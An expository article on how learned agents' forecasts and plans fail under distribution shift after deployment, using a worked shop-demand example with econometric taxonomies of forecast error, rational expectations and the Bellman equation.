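# Prediction and planning by AI agents when conditions change after deployment

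## Forecasts, plans and what can change after deployment

A learned agent is a computer program that chooses actions by rules it has learned from data. Programs that reorder warehouse goods, control traffic lights or move a robot arm can all be learned agents. Developers train an agent on records or simulations, then deploy it to work on live cases. It chooses actions based on expectations, formed in training, about what will happen next. These expectations tend to work well while the world generates data as it did before. When the world changes, they can be wrong in the same direction for a long time.

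Economists recognised this problem early. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, cite a warning from October 1941 that the economic relations of 1935–39 might no longer exist. They also explain that traditional forecasting theory assumes that the model represents the process well and that the process will stay much the same over the forecast period. If both assumptions hold, it is sensible to fit the best model to past data and use it. Developers who freeze an agent's parameters at deployment rely on the same two assumptions, even if they never state them.

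### From forecasts to plans

Take a shop that leaves the ordering of one product to an agent. From past sales the agent has learned that daily demand returns to a mean of 100 units, and it forecasts by the rule

forecast for tomorrow = 100 + 0.5 × (today's demand − 100).

The agent forecasts demand of 110 units after a day on which customers wanted 120, and 95 units after a day on which they wanted 90. Demand returns to an equilibrium mean of 100 units after a disturbance, with a fraction of 0.5 of the disturbance remaining the next day. Actual demand differs from the forecast by random errors with a standard deviation of 5 units. The agent has also learned that a price cut adds 10 units to demand on the day it applies.

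The rule is a forecasting model, which turns observations into a prediction but doesn't specify what to do. That is the role of a policy. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), in which a policy specifies the probability of each action in a given state. "Order enough to bring the shelf up to tomorrow's forecast plus ten" is a policy for the shop. An agent can also learn a policy directly from rewards, without an explicit model of its environment. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls this the model-free approach. A model-free agent still acts on what it learned in training, but engineers have no forecast of the environment to compare with what happens.

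A world model predicts the next state of an environment, or a compressed code of that state, from the present state and an action. Zidan and colleagues list three properties that distinguish it from an ordinary predictor. It takes actions as inputs, its output can serve as its next input so it can predict many steps ahead, and its predictions are used to make a decision instead of being the end product. Adding the 10 units for a price cut turns the shop's rule into a world model whose state is a single number. World models for robots and games usually start from images. An encoder compresses each image into a code, and a predictor estimates how the code changes with each action. Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 system, for example, reduced frames of 64 by 64 pixels to 32 numbers. A world model need not predict every detail of its environment. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, reached superhuman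 play in Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by predicting reward, value and policy without reconstructing the board or the screen.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) defines a planner as a decision model that evaluates counterfactual futures, meaning futures under the different actions open to the agent, and selects among those actions according to an objective. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls the world model descriptive and the planner normative. Separating the two makes failures easier to diagnose. For example, a shelf may be empty because the forecast was too low or because the objective penalized lost sales too little, and retraining the forecaster would not correct the penalty.

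Model predictive control, which chemical plants and oil refineries have used since the 1980s, joins a model to a planner in three steps:

1. Starting from the latest observation, the planner uses the model to work out the consequences of candidate sequences of actions over the next several periods, and picks the sequence with the lowest predicted cost.
2. The agent carries out the first action of that sequence, or the first few.
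3. The agent observes the result and plans again from there.

The shop's planner might compare orders and prices for the next five days, send tomorrow's order to the supplier, wait for the day's sales and then plan again. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) describes combining a world model with this kind of replanning as a standard recipe for planning towards a goal. Replanning protects the agent against bad luck, since each new plan starts from what actually happened. It helps less when the model is wrong, because the planner then optimises the wrong objective and small one-step errors can compound over the planning horizon, as Wang and colleagues point out.

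### What can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the process that generated the training data and the process the agent meets in use. The data can change without a shift, as in Wibowo and colleagues' example of obstacles that move one cell at every step under a fixed rule. If the obstacles begin to move two cells at a time, or at random, there is a shift because the rule has changed. In the shop, demand of 112 after a day of 120 is ordinary variation rather than a shift. A shift may be present from the first day of use, or it may occur while the agent is already at work.

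Statisticians classify shifts by which part of the process has changed. In covariate shift, the distribution of a model's inputs, x, changes, but the distribution of the outcome, y, for any given x stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. In concept shift, the distribution of y for a given x changes. The strict definition also requires the distribution of x to stay the same.

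*The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) illustrates covariate shift and concept shift with a traffic-signal controller whose inputs are the numbers of vehicles in each lane. If traffic grows, the controller receives counts that were not in its training data, which is covariate shift. Under concept shift, the counts may resemble those in the training data, but the traffic over the next few minutes differs from what followed such counts in training.

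Dynamics shift is a change in how an environment's next state depends on its present state and the agent's action. In one *AdaJEPA* test, the object that the agent steers through a simulated maze has a fifth of its usual mass, so the same force moves it faster. Dim lighting, by contrast, changes the image but not the physics. According to Wang and colleagues, changes in noise or lighting can disrupt a world model's encoder, while changes in friction or mass can disrupt its predictor.

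Duke University's *Stationarity and differencing* defines a stationary time series as one whose statistical properties, such as mean, variance and autocorrelation (how strongly values at different times are correlated), are constant over time. While the shop's rule holds, demand is stationary even though it changes every day, varying around a mean of 100 with a standard deviation of about 5.8. Forecasters call a lasting change in the parameters of the process, starting at some point in time, a structural break. A structural break that moves the mean to which the variable tends to return is a location shift.

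### The shop after a location shift

Some time after deployment, the equilibrium mean of demand rises from 100 to 140. The agent isn't told and keeps using 100. Everything else stays the same, including the factor of 0.5 and the effect of a price cut. If we ignore random errors and assume demand is 100 just before the change, the first three days run as follows.

| Day | Forecast from the evening before | Actual demand | Error (demand minus forecast) |
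|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 | 20 |
| 2 | 110 | 130 | 20 |
| 3 | 115 | 135 | 20 |

Each day, demand moves half of the remaining distance to 140. The forecast also rises, but it stays 20 below demand because the rule keeps pulling it towards the old mean. Demand eventually settles at 140 and the forecast at 120.

Several labels for shifts fit this break. It is a concept shift because the relation between today's demand and tomorrow's has changed. A day of 100 used to be followed by another of about 100 and is now followed by one of about 120. Covariate shift follows within days, since today's outcome is tomorrow's input and the agent begins to see values near 140, far outside its training data. The break is also formally a dynamics shift, since the next state depends differently on the present one, although the agent's own action works exactly as before. "Location shift" is the most useful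 name because it identifies the parameter that changed.

If demand were noisy, the agent would first have to distinguish a lasting change from an unusual day. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes a language model managing stock through an artificial jump in demand. Demand had averaged about 100, then reached 273 in period 16 and 170 in period 17. At period 17 the model wrote that this could be either an outlier or a new seasonal regime, and by period 18 it treated the higher demand as sustained. That jump was very large. In the shop, an error of 20 would look suspicious after a single day because it is four times the usual standard deviation. But if the mean rose by 8 units, the average daily error would be only 4, which could pass for noise for quite a while.

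### How wrong the forecasts are

The forecast origin is the moment when the agent makes a forecast, using the latest data then available. In the table, it moves forward one day at a time. According to documentation from the R Project, which maintains a statistical programming language, testers of forecasting models also prefer a rolling origin like this because an outlier or a level shift in the data may let a poor model beat a more appropriate one when there is only one fixed origin.

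Bias is the average forecast error, sign included. The variance of the errors is their average squared distance from that average, so it measures scatter and ignores any constant mistake. RMSFE, the root mean square forecast error, is the square root of the average squared error, and it combines the other two:

RMSFE² = bias² + variance.

Before the break, the shop's forecasts have a bias of 0, a variance of 25 and an RMSFE of 5. After it, the variance is still 25, but the bias is 20, and the RMSFE rises to √(400 + 25), or about 20.6. Economists use the term "forecast failure" for such a marked deterioration relative to the model's past record.

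Real forecasts show the same mixture. Castle and colleagues fitted an autoregression, a model that predicts a series from its own past values, to British economic growth from 1958 to 2007. They then used it to forecast annual growth one quarter ahead for the 14 quarters from early 2008 to mid-2011. Growth was on average 1.1 percentage points lower than forecast (a bias of −1.1), and the root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE) was 1.6 points. The squared bias therefore makes up a little under half of the mean squared error. This share matters because errors with the same sign do not cancel out over time, as when a shop under-orders by 20 units every day.

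An agent that plans several days ahead faces errors larger than the one-day error. On the evening of day 1, with demand at 120, the agent's model predicts 110, 105 and 102.5 for the next three days. The true path, again without noise, is 130, 135 and 137.5. The errors are 20, 30 and 35, and they approach 40 further out. If the supplier needs several days' notice, daily replanning comes too late to change the orders already on their way.

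### Recovering the forecast and trusting the plan

This raises two questions, the first of which is how the agent can forecast well again. It could do so without finding out why demand rose, for instance by adding its latest error of 20 to its next forecast. Any such correction has to allow for noise and for the possibility that the latest error was a one-off.

The second question is when the agent can trust a plan built on its model. A good forecasting record is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Suppose the mean stays at 100 but customers stop responding to price cuts, and the agent has had no reason to cut prices. Its forecasts remain as accurate as before. The error appears only when the planner has surplus stock and cuts the price, expecting 10 extra sales that don't happen. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) treats the general case, in which part of the environment changes but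 the distribution of everything the agent experiences under its current policy stays the same. The agent can then detect the change only through targeted interventions, which are actions it would not otherwise take.

Wibowo and colleagues construct an example in which 70 per cent of an agent's episodes at first begin on the left side of its world and 30 per cent on the right. The camera shows the side correctly. Later the proportions swap, but the camera now shows a mirror image. The agent therefore sees "left" 70 per cent of the time in both periods, and it cannot detect the change until it moves and its movements appear reversed.

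Updating the model on fresh data is not always enough either. Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026) argue in *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* that an agent which retrains only on the outcomes of its own choices can fit those outcomes accurately and still be wrong about the actions that would have reached its goal. According to *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026), a model that predicts outcomes from observed actions does not automatically predict what happens when an agent intervenes. For example, if the shop's manager used to cut prices only before holidays, the holidays may account for some of the 10 units.

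Some decisions can still be good when forecasts are poor. After the move to 140, the shop's forecasts are 20 units too low, but its estimate of the effect of a price cut is as accurate as before. To decide whether to cut the price, a planner needs only the difference in demand between cutting it and leaving it alone, which it would still estimate at 10 units. The same planner's stock orders, however, would fall short every day.

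## Which changes make forecasts fail

The shop's forecasts failed after only the mean of demand changed. The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry have argued since the 1990s that this is the typical case. In *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (2010), they call such shifts "the key culprit" behind forecast failure. Their claim is about forecasts that stay too high or stay too low. Other changes can also make forecasts worse, but by making the errors more scattered.

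Traditional forecasting theory assumed a good model and a largely unchanged world. Clements and Hendry replaced these with two weaker assumptions, which Castle and colleagues restate: models are simplifications that are wrong in many ways, and economies evolve and occasionally shift abruptly. Under these assumptions, the model that best fits the past is no longer the obvious choice for forecasting, because a model with a worse fit may adapt faster. Since every model has many faults, we need to know which ones do lasting damage to forecasts.

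### Six sources of error

Let m be the old mean of demand and r its persistence, the fraction of a disturbance that remains the next day. In the shop, m is 100 and r is 0.5. Just after the agent has made a forecast, a break changes them to m′ and r′. The agent's model uses its own values, M and R, which may differ from the true ones. Demand on the day of the forecast is y, and the shop's records show Y. The forecast for h days ahead is

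forecast = M + Rʰ(Y − M),

and the actual demand turns out to be

outcome = m′ + r′ʰ(y − m′) + noise.

Subtracting the forecast from the outcome and rearranging gives six terms.

| Source of the error | Term | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Changed mean | (1 − r′ʰ)(m′ − m) | Not zero |
| Changed persistence | (r′ʰ − rʰ)(y − m) | Zero, since y averages m |
| Wrong mean in the model | (1 − Rʰ)(m − M) | Zero if the model learned its mean freely from a record without unnoticed breaks |
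| Wrong persistence in the model | (rʰ − Rʰ)(y − m) | About zero |
| Wrong latest figure | Rʰ(y − Y) | Zero unless the records are biased |
| Accumulated noise | The new random errors, each shrunk by r′ for every day since it occurred | Zero |

This is the one-variable case of a taxonomy that *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique* (Hendry, 2000) sets out for many variables. The full taxonomy has eight terms because it splits each of the model's two faults into estimation error, which more data would fix, and mis-specification, which would remain.

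**Changed mean.** If persistence stays the same, the bias h days ahead is

(1 − rʰ) × (change in the mean).

This accounts for the shop's errors of 20, 30 and 35 units (40 times 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875) and for their limit of 40. Longer plans have larger errors because their forecasts rely more on the mean, which is now wrong. A forecast for tomorrow gives half its weight to today's demand, which already reflects any part of the shift that has happened, while a forecast for next week depends almost entirely on the mean. Because the formula doesn't contain y, the shop's one-day error stayed the same while demand moved towards its new mean.

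When persistence is high, anyone who checks only one-day errors can miss a shift. With r at 0.9, the same 40-unit shift produces a bias of 4 in one-day forecasts, which is less than the usual noise, and a bias of 26 in ten-day forecasts.

**Changed persistence.** If r rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while the mean stays at 100, the agent forecasts 110 after a day of 120, but demand averages 116, an error of +6. After a day of 80 it forecasts 90, but demand averages 84, an error of −6. These errors cancel over time. Once demand has settled into its new pattern, the RMSFE is 5.6 instead of 5, compared with 20.6 after the location shift. Statistical tests also tend to miss such changes. However, the errors cancel only when averaged over all days, so a planner that makes its important decisions after busy days would face mostly positive errors.

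Whether a change in persistence moves the mean depends on whether the intercept also changes. The shop's rule can also be written as 50 + 0.5 × (today's demand), where 50 is the intercept and 0.5 is the persistence, and its mean is then 50/(1 − 0.5) = 100. If persistence rises to 0.6 and the intercept stays at 50, the mean becomes 125. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, call this an induced shift, and call the shift direct when the intercept changes. In the example with persistence of 0.8, the parameters changed more but the mean stayed at 100, because the fall in the intercept from 50 to 20 offset the rise in persistence.

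**Wrong mean in the model.** Estimation error is usually a minor problem here. If the agent learned from 400 days of sales, its mean would typically be off by about half a unit, which adds a quarter of a unit to the one-day error. The zero average in the table is taken over the training records the agent might have had, but any particular agent's estimation error is permanent. An unnoticed break in the training data is more serious, because the learned mean then lies between the old level and the new one.

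Even so, a model that fits data containing a sudden shift poorly can still forecast well. Castle, Doornik and Hendry fitted a simple autoregression to monthly British GDP for 2019 and 2020, which included the Covid lockdowns, and forecast January 2021 to June 2022 one month ahead. The model fitted the collapse very badly, yet its forecast errors were far smaller than its errors on the training data. A version with extra terms for particular months fitted the collapse closely but forecast badly. They explain that the simple model succeeded because an unmodelled shift pushes the estimate of persistence towards 1. The factor (1 − Rʰ) then approaches zero, so the wrong mean has little effect on the forecast. The version with extra terms may have failed because it ignored changes in persistence, but they also mention overfitting and an unlucky starting month.

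If the agent had learned a persistence of 0.6 instead of the correct 0.5, it would forecast too high after busy days and too low after quiet ones. These errors cancel on average, as they do when the persistence itself changes.

**Wrong latest figure.** If the till shows 130 when customers wanted 120, the forecasts for the next three days are too high by 5, 2.5 and 1.25 units. This error shrinks as the forecast looks further ahead, whereas the bias from a location shift grows. A till that started to overcount every day would cause systematic errors. Hendry lists mismeasurement as a possible source of systematic failure but sets it aside because later, corrected data remove it.

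The standard deviation of the accumulated noise rises from 5 units one day ahead to 5.6 two days ahead, and levels off at about 5.8. Over the same horizons, the bias from the changed mean doubles from 20 to 40 units.

A change in the mean is therefore the main source of forecast errors that persist in one direction, as Hendry concluded. This conclusion depends on the conditions in the table: the model learns the mean freely, its training data contain no unnoticed breaks, and the recent data are reliable.

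The conclusion also applies only to errors that are persistently positive or negative on average. Suppose the standard deviation of the shop's daily noise tripled to 15 while the mean stayed at 100. The RMSFE would triple too, and most people would call that forecast failure. *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory* (2024) points out that formal tests that measure loss by squared errors can also register a change in variance as a breakdown. The two failures need different responses. A shop can handle greater variance by holding more safety stock, but after a location shift it orders too little every day until it corrects its estimate of the mean.

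### Good models that fail and poor models that don't

In a stationary world, leaving a variable out of a model doesn't cause forecast failure. Suppose each degree above the seasonal norm adds 2 units to the shop's demand. Temperature varies around the norm with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees, so the weather contributes 3 units of scatter. Other causes contribute 4, and since variances add (9 + 16 = 25), the total is the 5 units seen in the agent's past record. An agent with an accurate weather forecast would have an RMSFE of 4. An agent without one would have an RMSFE of 5 but no bias, because warm and cold days cancel. It wouldn't suffer forecast failure either, because its past record already includes the extra scatter.

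Castle and colleagues prove this for any number of omitted variables. Each variable enters the equation as a deviation from its own mean, so leaving it out removes a term that averages zero. Hendry's *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting* (2005) shows more generally that having less information makes forecasts less accurate but does not bias them.

Knowing the old process exactly doesn't protect a forecaster from a location shift. The shop's agent had M = m and R = r, so the model itself had neither fault, but its one-day forecasts still fell 20 units short.

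When the mean of an input changes, either agent's forecasts can become biased, depending on how customers respond. Suppose the normal temperature rises permanently by 3 degrees. If customers respond to warmth as before, this adds 6 units to demand each day, and because half of any increase carries over to the next day, mean demand settles at 112. The agent that reads the weather forecast stays unbiased. The other agent now forecasts 6 units too little every day, because the weather it leaves out, which was harmless to omit before, now causes a location shift. If customers get used to the warmth instead, mean demand stays at 100. The agent without the weather forecast then does fine, while the agent that reads it forecasts 6 units too much because it still measures temperature from the old norm.

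The second case matters for Castle and colleagues' claim that if the long-run mean of the outcome stays constant, every other parameter can change, including the means of the inputs, without biasing the forecasts. The claim is right for changes in the coefficients. If the effect of a degree doubled from 2 units to 4, the better-informed agent's RMSFE would rise from 4 to 5, but its forecasts would remain unbiased. The claim holds for changes in the means of the inputs only if the model measures its inputs from their new means.

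Whether forecasts fail after a change can depend on the choice of model, as British unemployment after 2008 shows. In 1991–92 GDP fell by 2 per cent and unemployment rose from 7 to 10 per cent. In 2008–09 GDP fell by 6 per cent, but unemployment rose only from 5.5 to 8 per cent. Castle and colleagues compared two models of unemployment estimated on data from 1990–2008. The model based on GDP growth predicted a large rise that didn't happen. The other used the gap between the real interest rate and real growth, which reflected the Bank of England's drastic interest rate cuts, and it forecast far better. The comparison covers only a few annual forecasts, so it is more an illustration than a test. It supports Clements and Hendry's view that a structural break is as much a feature of the model as of the process being forecast.

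A model that includes the right variable may still fail if nobody can forecast that variable. Hendry uses the oil crisis of the 1970s as an example. Models without oil prices would have forecast inflation wrongly, and so would models with oil prices, unless they had also predicted the crisis. The models would have differed only afterwards, when the inflation equation with oil prices would have fit again.

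The effect of a change also depends on how a model sets the normal level. The shop's agent stores it as a fixed number, but many forecasting methods estimate it from recent data. In an experiment with artificial monthly series, *SynForecast* (2026) inserted a single level shift of three times the typical standard deviation at different points before the forecasts began. NHITS, a neural network that uses only the last 18 observations, was almost unaffected by shifts before that window and strongly affected by shifts inside it. AutoETS, a statistical smoothing method fitted to the whole history, lost only a little accuracy if the shift came six or more observations before the forecasts began.

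### Three kinds of unpredictability

The taxonomy sorts errors by their source. In *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, Hendry and Mizon instead distinguish three kinds of unpredictability by what a forecaster could have known beforehand.

A variable is *intrinsically* unpredictable if the available information doesn't change its probability distribution. The roll of a die and the daily noise in the shop are examples. This property depends on how one measures the variable. Hendry points out that a random walk, a series that moves by a new random step each day, is highly predictable in its level but unpredictable in its changes. Some financial returns don't meet the definition even though nobody can predict whether they will be up or down, because large movements tend to follow large movements, which makes the variance predictable.

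*Instance* unpredictability arises when a distribution has a non-negligible chance of extreme draws, whose timing and size nobody knows in advance. The first day after a location shift looks just like such a draw. An error of four standard deviations or more, like the shop's, has a probability of at most 1 in 16 by Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. One such error is therefore weak evidence of a shift. Hendry and Mizon note that a run of extreme draws is improbable. If the errors are independent, two in a row have a probability of at most 1 in 256, and three at most 1 in 4,096.

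Under *extrinsic* unpredictability, the distribution shifts unforeseeably, so even correctly calculated probabilities become wrong. Location shifts are usually the most damaging kind. The boundary with instance unpredictability again depends on what is measured. If a share price falls by a third in one day and stays there, the series of daily changes contains one extreme draw, while the series of prices has a location shift.

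A forecaster that relies on past values cannot react to a shift until it shows up in the data. The neural forecasters tested in *Beyond Average Error through Oracle-Informed Stress Tests for Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) gave bit-for-bit identical forecasts for shifted and unshifted series until they had seen observations from after the shift. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (2026) calls for tests that separate local events, which begin and end, from lasting changes of regime. It argues that a benchmark without this separation cannot distinguish a model that recovers after a shock from one that never adjusts to a new regime.

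### Where the vocabularies differ

Econometricians write about structural breaks, and machine-learning researchers about data shift and concept drift. *Monitoring Machine Learning Forecasts for Platform Data Streams* (2024) reviews both literatures as work on instability. Their terms match most closely in the distinction between external and internal breaks, which Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2008) make in *Forecasting with Equilibrium-correction Models during Structural Breaks*. As Hendry and Mizon use the terms, an external break changes the process that generates the inputs, much like covariate shift, while an internal break changes the relation between inputs and outcome, much like concept shift. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) makes a similar distinction and notes that the two changes need not happen at the same time.

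The match is only rough, as the shop's examples show.

| Change in the shop | Nearest machine-learning label | Effect on one-day forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rises from 100 to 140 | Concept shift, soon joined by covariate shift | 20 units too low every day |
| Persistence rises from 0.5 to 0.8, mean stays at 100 | Concept shift | No bias, RMSFE 5.6 instead of 5 |
| Noise triples, mean stays at 100 | Concept shift | No bias, RMSFE 15 |
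| Climate warms, customers respond as before, agent reads the weather forecast | Covariate shift | No bias |
| The same, but the agent has no weather forecast | Concept shift | 6 units too low every day |
| Price cuts stop working | Dynamics shift | None until the agent cuts the price |

Four of the six rows are labeled "concept shift", and their effects range from slight to severe. The label does not indicate whether the change averages out. The two climate rows describe the same event but have different labels, only because one agent has an input that the other lacks. Recoding the inputs can also change how an event is classified. Hendry and Mizon note that transforming correlated inputs into uncorrelated ones can turn an external break into an internal one.

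The word "dynamics" is especially confusing because Hendry's taxonomy and reinforcement learning define it differently. In Hendry's taxonomy, a change in dynamics is a change in persistence, which is separate from a change in the mean. In reinforcement learning, dynamics means the whole rule that determines the next state. The shop's move from 100 to 140 is therefore a dynamics shift in reinforcement learning but not in Hendry's taxonomy.

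Unlike the machine-learning labels, Hendry and Mizon's classes depend on what people knew beforehand. A tax rise announced a year ahead can change mean demand as much as a competitor's sudden closure. Both are concept shifts for an agent that sees only past sales, but the tax rise is not extrinsically unpredictable to anyone who has read the announcement.

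## Rational expectations and why they fail across a break

Before the break, the shop's agent had learned the demand process exactly, and its errors averaged zero. Economists would say that it had rational expectations, meaning that what it expected equalled the process's true conditional expectation, which is the average outcome given the available information. Much of modern macroeconomics assumes that households and firms form expectations this way. An agent trained on plenty of data can come close to this, but only for the process that generated the data.

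### Muth's hypothesis

In 1961 the economist John Muth proposed rational expectations, the hypothesis that firms' expectations about prices tend to centre on what the relevant theory predicts from the same information. *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (Moll, 2025) works through Muth's example, in which suppliers decide how much to produce one period before they sell. Suppose that buyers take one unit less for each extra pound on the price, and that suppliers produce one unit more for each extra pound they expect. If all suppliers expect a price 10 pounds above its long-run average, they produce 10 units more than average, and the price must fall to 10 pounds below average before buyers will take them. Only an expectation of the long-run average price is correct on average, so under Muth's hypothesis that is what suppliers tend to expect. Random shocks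 to supply still move the price, so suppliers make mistakes, but the mistakes cancel out.

Earlier models assumed that people forecast prices by applying a fixed rule to past prices. Moll quotes Robert Lucas and Edward Prescott's 1971 objection that, under such a rule, forecasts would differ from actual prices in ways that were persistent, costly and easy to correct. Lucas and Prescott also extended Muth's idea from averages to whole probability distributions. Assuming rational expectations was also convenient, because economists could use the model to compute what people expected instead of having to measure it.

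The rational expectations objection to fixed forecasting rules is persuasive when the world is stationary, because people who are wrong in the same direction year after year have the data to notice. Just after a break, though, they have almost no relevant data.

### Forecasts of later forecasts

Rational expectations must also be consistent over time. Under the law of iterated expectations, today's forecast for a given day equals the average of the forecasts the agent might make tomorrow for that day. After a day on which customers wanted 120 units, the shop's agent forecasts 110 for tomorrow and 105 for the day after. Tomorrow's demand is equally likely to be 116 or 104. If it is 116, the agent will raise the second forecast to 108, and if it is 104, the agent will lower it to 102. These two forecasts average 105, so the expected revision is zero. An agent that could predict an upward revision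 would have reason to make it now.

Planning over several periods depends on this consistency. The value of ordering stock today depends on what the agent can do tomorrow, when it will know more, and the value of tomorrow's options depends in turn on the day after. Economists use the law to solve dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, in which households and firms plan ahead under uncertainty while prices balance supply and demand. Many central banks have such models.

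To prove the law, we multiply the probability of each level of demand tomorrow by the probability of each level the day after, given tomorrow's, and sum over tomorrow's levels. This gives the right distribution of demand for the day after only if both probabilities come from the same process.

### What a break does to the forecast

Hendry and Mizon (2010), in *On the Mathematical Basis of Inter-temporal Optimization*, argue that neither the best forecast nor the law of iterated expectations survives an unanticipated break. Their case against the forecast has three premises and a conclusion:

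1. The predictor with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the distribution that will generate the outcome, given the available information.
2. When the agent makes its forecast, it has data only from past distributions.
3. An unanticipated break makes the distribution of the outcome differ from the past ones.
4. The agent's expectation is therefore the mean of the wrong distribution, and if the break has moved the mean, the forecast is biased.

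Hendry and Mizon argue that a familiar proof of zero average error fails across a break. The proof writes the outcome as its conditional expectation plus an error and takes expectations of both sides, but those expectations average over the distribution the agent used, while the outcome comes from the new one. In the shop, the first day's error averages 0 under the old process and 20 under the new process that generates the sales. Hendry and Mizon recommend dating the variable, the information and the distribution in every expectation. The usual notation omits the distribution's date, which hides the mistake.

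Once the conditional expectation from the old process is biased, it is no longer the best predictor. Adding a constant c to the forecast changes the average squared error by c² − 2c × bias, where bias is the average amount by which the outcome exceeds the forecast. With a bias of 20, adding any amount between 0 and 40 units reduces the error, and adding 20 reduces it from 425 to 25. However, an agent that doesn't know about the shift can't choose c in advance, and a constant with the wrong sign would increase the error.

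The law of iterated expectations fails in the shop as follows. Demand is 100, and the agent forecasts 100 for two days ahead. Overnight the mean moves to 140, so the next day's demand averages 120. Suppose the agent then learns the new process completely. Its forecast for the following day becomes

140 + 0.5 × (120 − 140) = 130.

The average revision is 30 units instead of zero.

Hendry and Mizon divide such a revision into news about the variable and the shift in the distribution. If the next day's demand is 126, the informed agent forecasts 133, a revision of 33 units. Three units are news from the day's random variation, which averages zero over many possible days. The other 30 come from replacing the old process with the new one. Economic theory usually allows only for the news.

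An agent that keeps its old rule also makes forecast revisions that don't average zero. It sees demand of 120 and raises its forecast for the following day from 100 to 110. The next day, it sees demand of 130 and raises another forecast from 105 to 115. The revisions average 10 units upward, half of the daily error. A run of revisions in the same direction is therefore a warning sign, although under the agent's model each one is due to chance.

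Rational expectations match the true process by definition, so an agent that held them would have had to forecast 120 on the evening before the shift, which assumes that it foresaw the break. A weaker version lets the agent be surprised once and know the new process from then on. Hendry and Mizon point out that forecasts would then recover after one period, but that this requires learning several parameters from a single error. After demand of 100, the expected demand for the next day would be 120 if the mean had moved to 140 with persistence still at 0.5, but also if the mean had moved to 200 and persistence to 0.8. The forecasts for the day after that would be 130 and 136 respectively, and the eventual levels 140 and 200. If the 20 extra units were merely noise, the right forecast would be 110.

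Hendry and Mizon illustrated this ambiguity with artificial data in a column for VoxEU, an economics website. Different changes to the parameters of a two-variable system produced nearly the same V-shaped fall and recovery. They concluded that the mathematical basis of DSGE models fails when distributions shift, "like a fire station automatically burning down at every outbreak of a fire". That conclusion is too strong for models with forward-looking agents in general, because the argument applies only to those whose agents treat the present distribution as permanent. In those models, the problem grows with the size of the shift.

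### The Bellman equation after a dynamics shift

The same reasoning extends to reinforcement learning. What follows is a derivation from standard definitions, not a result from Hendry and Mizon's papers.

Many reinforcement learners estimate a value function, V, which gives the total reward the agent can expect from a state onwards, with later rewards discounted. Chen, Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Monetary Model*, use the standard consistency condition for such estimates, the Bellman equation. For a fixed policy and a discount factor g, it reads

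V(state) = average of [reward + g × V(next state)].

The value of a state is thus an expectation of a later expectation, much like a forecast for two days ahead. The temporal-difference error compares the two sides after a single step:

error = reward + g × V(next state) − V(state).

If V solves the Bellman equation under the training dynamics, this error averages zero in training. After a dynamics shift, the average on the right of the Bellman equation uses new probabilities while V still reflects the old ones. The mean error becomes

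new average of [reward + g × V(next state)] − old average of the same quantity,

which need not be zero.

Suppose the shop earns one pound per unit of the next day's demand, never runs out of stock, and discounts future earnings by a factor of 0.9 per day. Under the old process, a day with demand of 100 has a value of 1,000 pounds, and each extra unit of demand adds about 0.91 pounds. After the mean moves to 140, the temporal-difference error averages about 36 pounds every day. The agent's estimate is about 364 pounds below the true value, because the same shortfall recurs on every future day and the discounted sum is ten times the daily error.

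Such an error doesn't always lead to bad decisions. In this example the estimate is 364 pounds too low whatever today's demand is, so the ranking of actions that only affect demand stays the same. A change in how customers respond to prices could alter the ranking. A dynamics shift can also leave the mean error at zero. If the noise triples but the mean stays the same, the errors here still average zero because V rises linearly with demand. Errors can also have a non-zero average without any shift, for instance because training stopped too early or the agent is trying out random actions. An engineer who monitors these errors therefore needs a baseline from before deployment.

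### Beliefs that allow for breaks

A Bayesian agent has a direct answer to Hendry and Mizon. It can assign probabilities to possible breaks and average over them, instead of assuming that the present process will last. Suppose it gives a 10 per cent chance to the mean moving to 140 tonight, and expects to find out tomorrow. Its forecast for two days ahead is

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 130 = 103.

Tomorrow the agent will forecast 100 on average if there was no shift and 130 if there was, and the weighted average is again 103, so the law of iterated expectations holds within the agent's own beliefs. Hendry and Mizon agree that the law holds when every expectation uses the same distribution.

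If the shift occurs, the average revision is 27 units, hardly better than 30. If it doesn't, the revision is −3. These revisions average zero only if shifts happen on one such night in ten. A prior over breaks therefore makes the agent consistent and, if the prior is accurate, unbiased over many occasions. It doesn't remove the error when a break comes, and it makes the forecast 3 units too high the rest of the time.

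Giving the shift some probability in advance helps more after the shift has happened, because the agent can then recognise it. Suppose the agent had given the shift a chance of one in a thousand. If the agent considers no other explanation and the noise is normally distributed, one day of demand at 120 raises that probability to about 75 per cent. An agent that had given the shift no chance would never come to believe in it, whatever it observed.

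The disagreement is thus about whether breaks themselves follow a stable pattern that an agent can learn. Hendry and Mizon assume that no higher-level process explains all changes. If one does, the Bayesian can treat a break as an unlikely draw from a known distribution. Otherwise, the Bayesian's beliefs may be wrong even though they are consistent. Moll describes a similar distinction between consistent and correct beliefs in the work of Klaus Adam and Albert Marcet, who call an agent *internally rational* if it makes the best plans given a consistent set of beliefs, even if it doesn't know the true probabilities of things outside its control.

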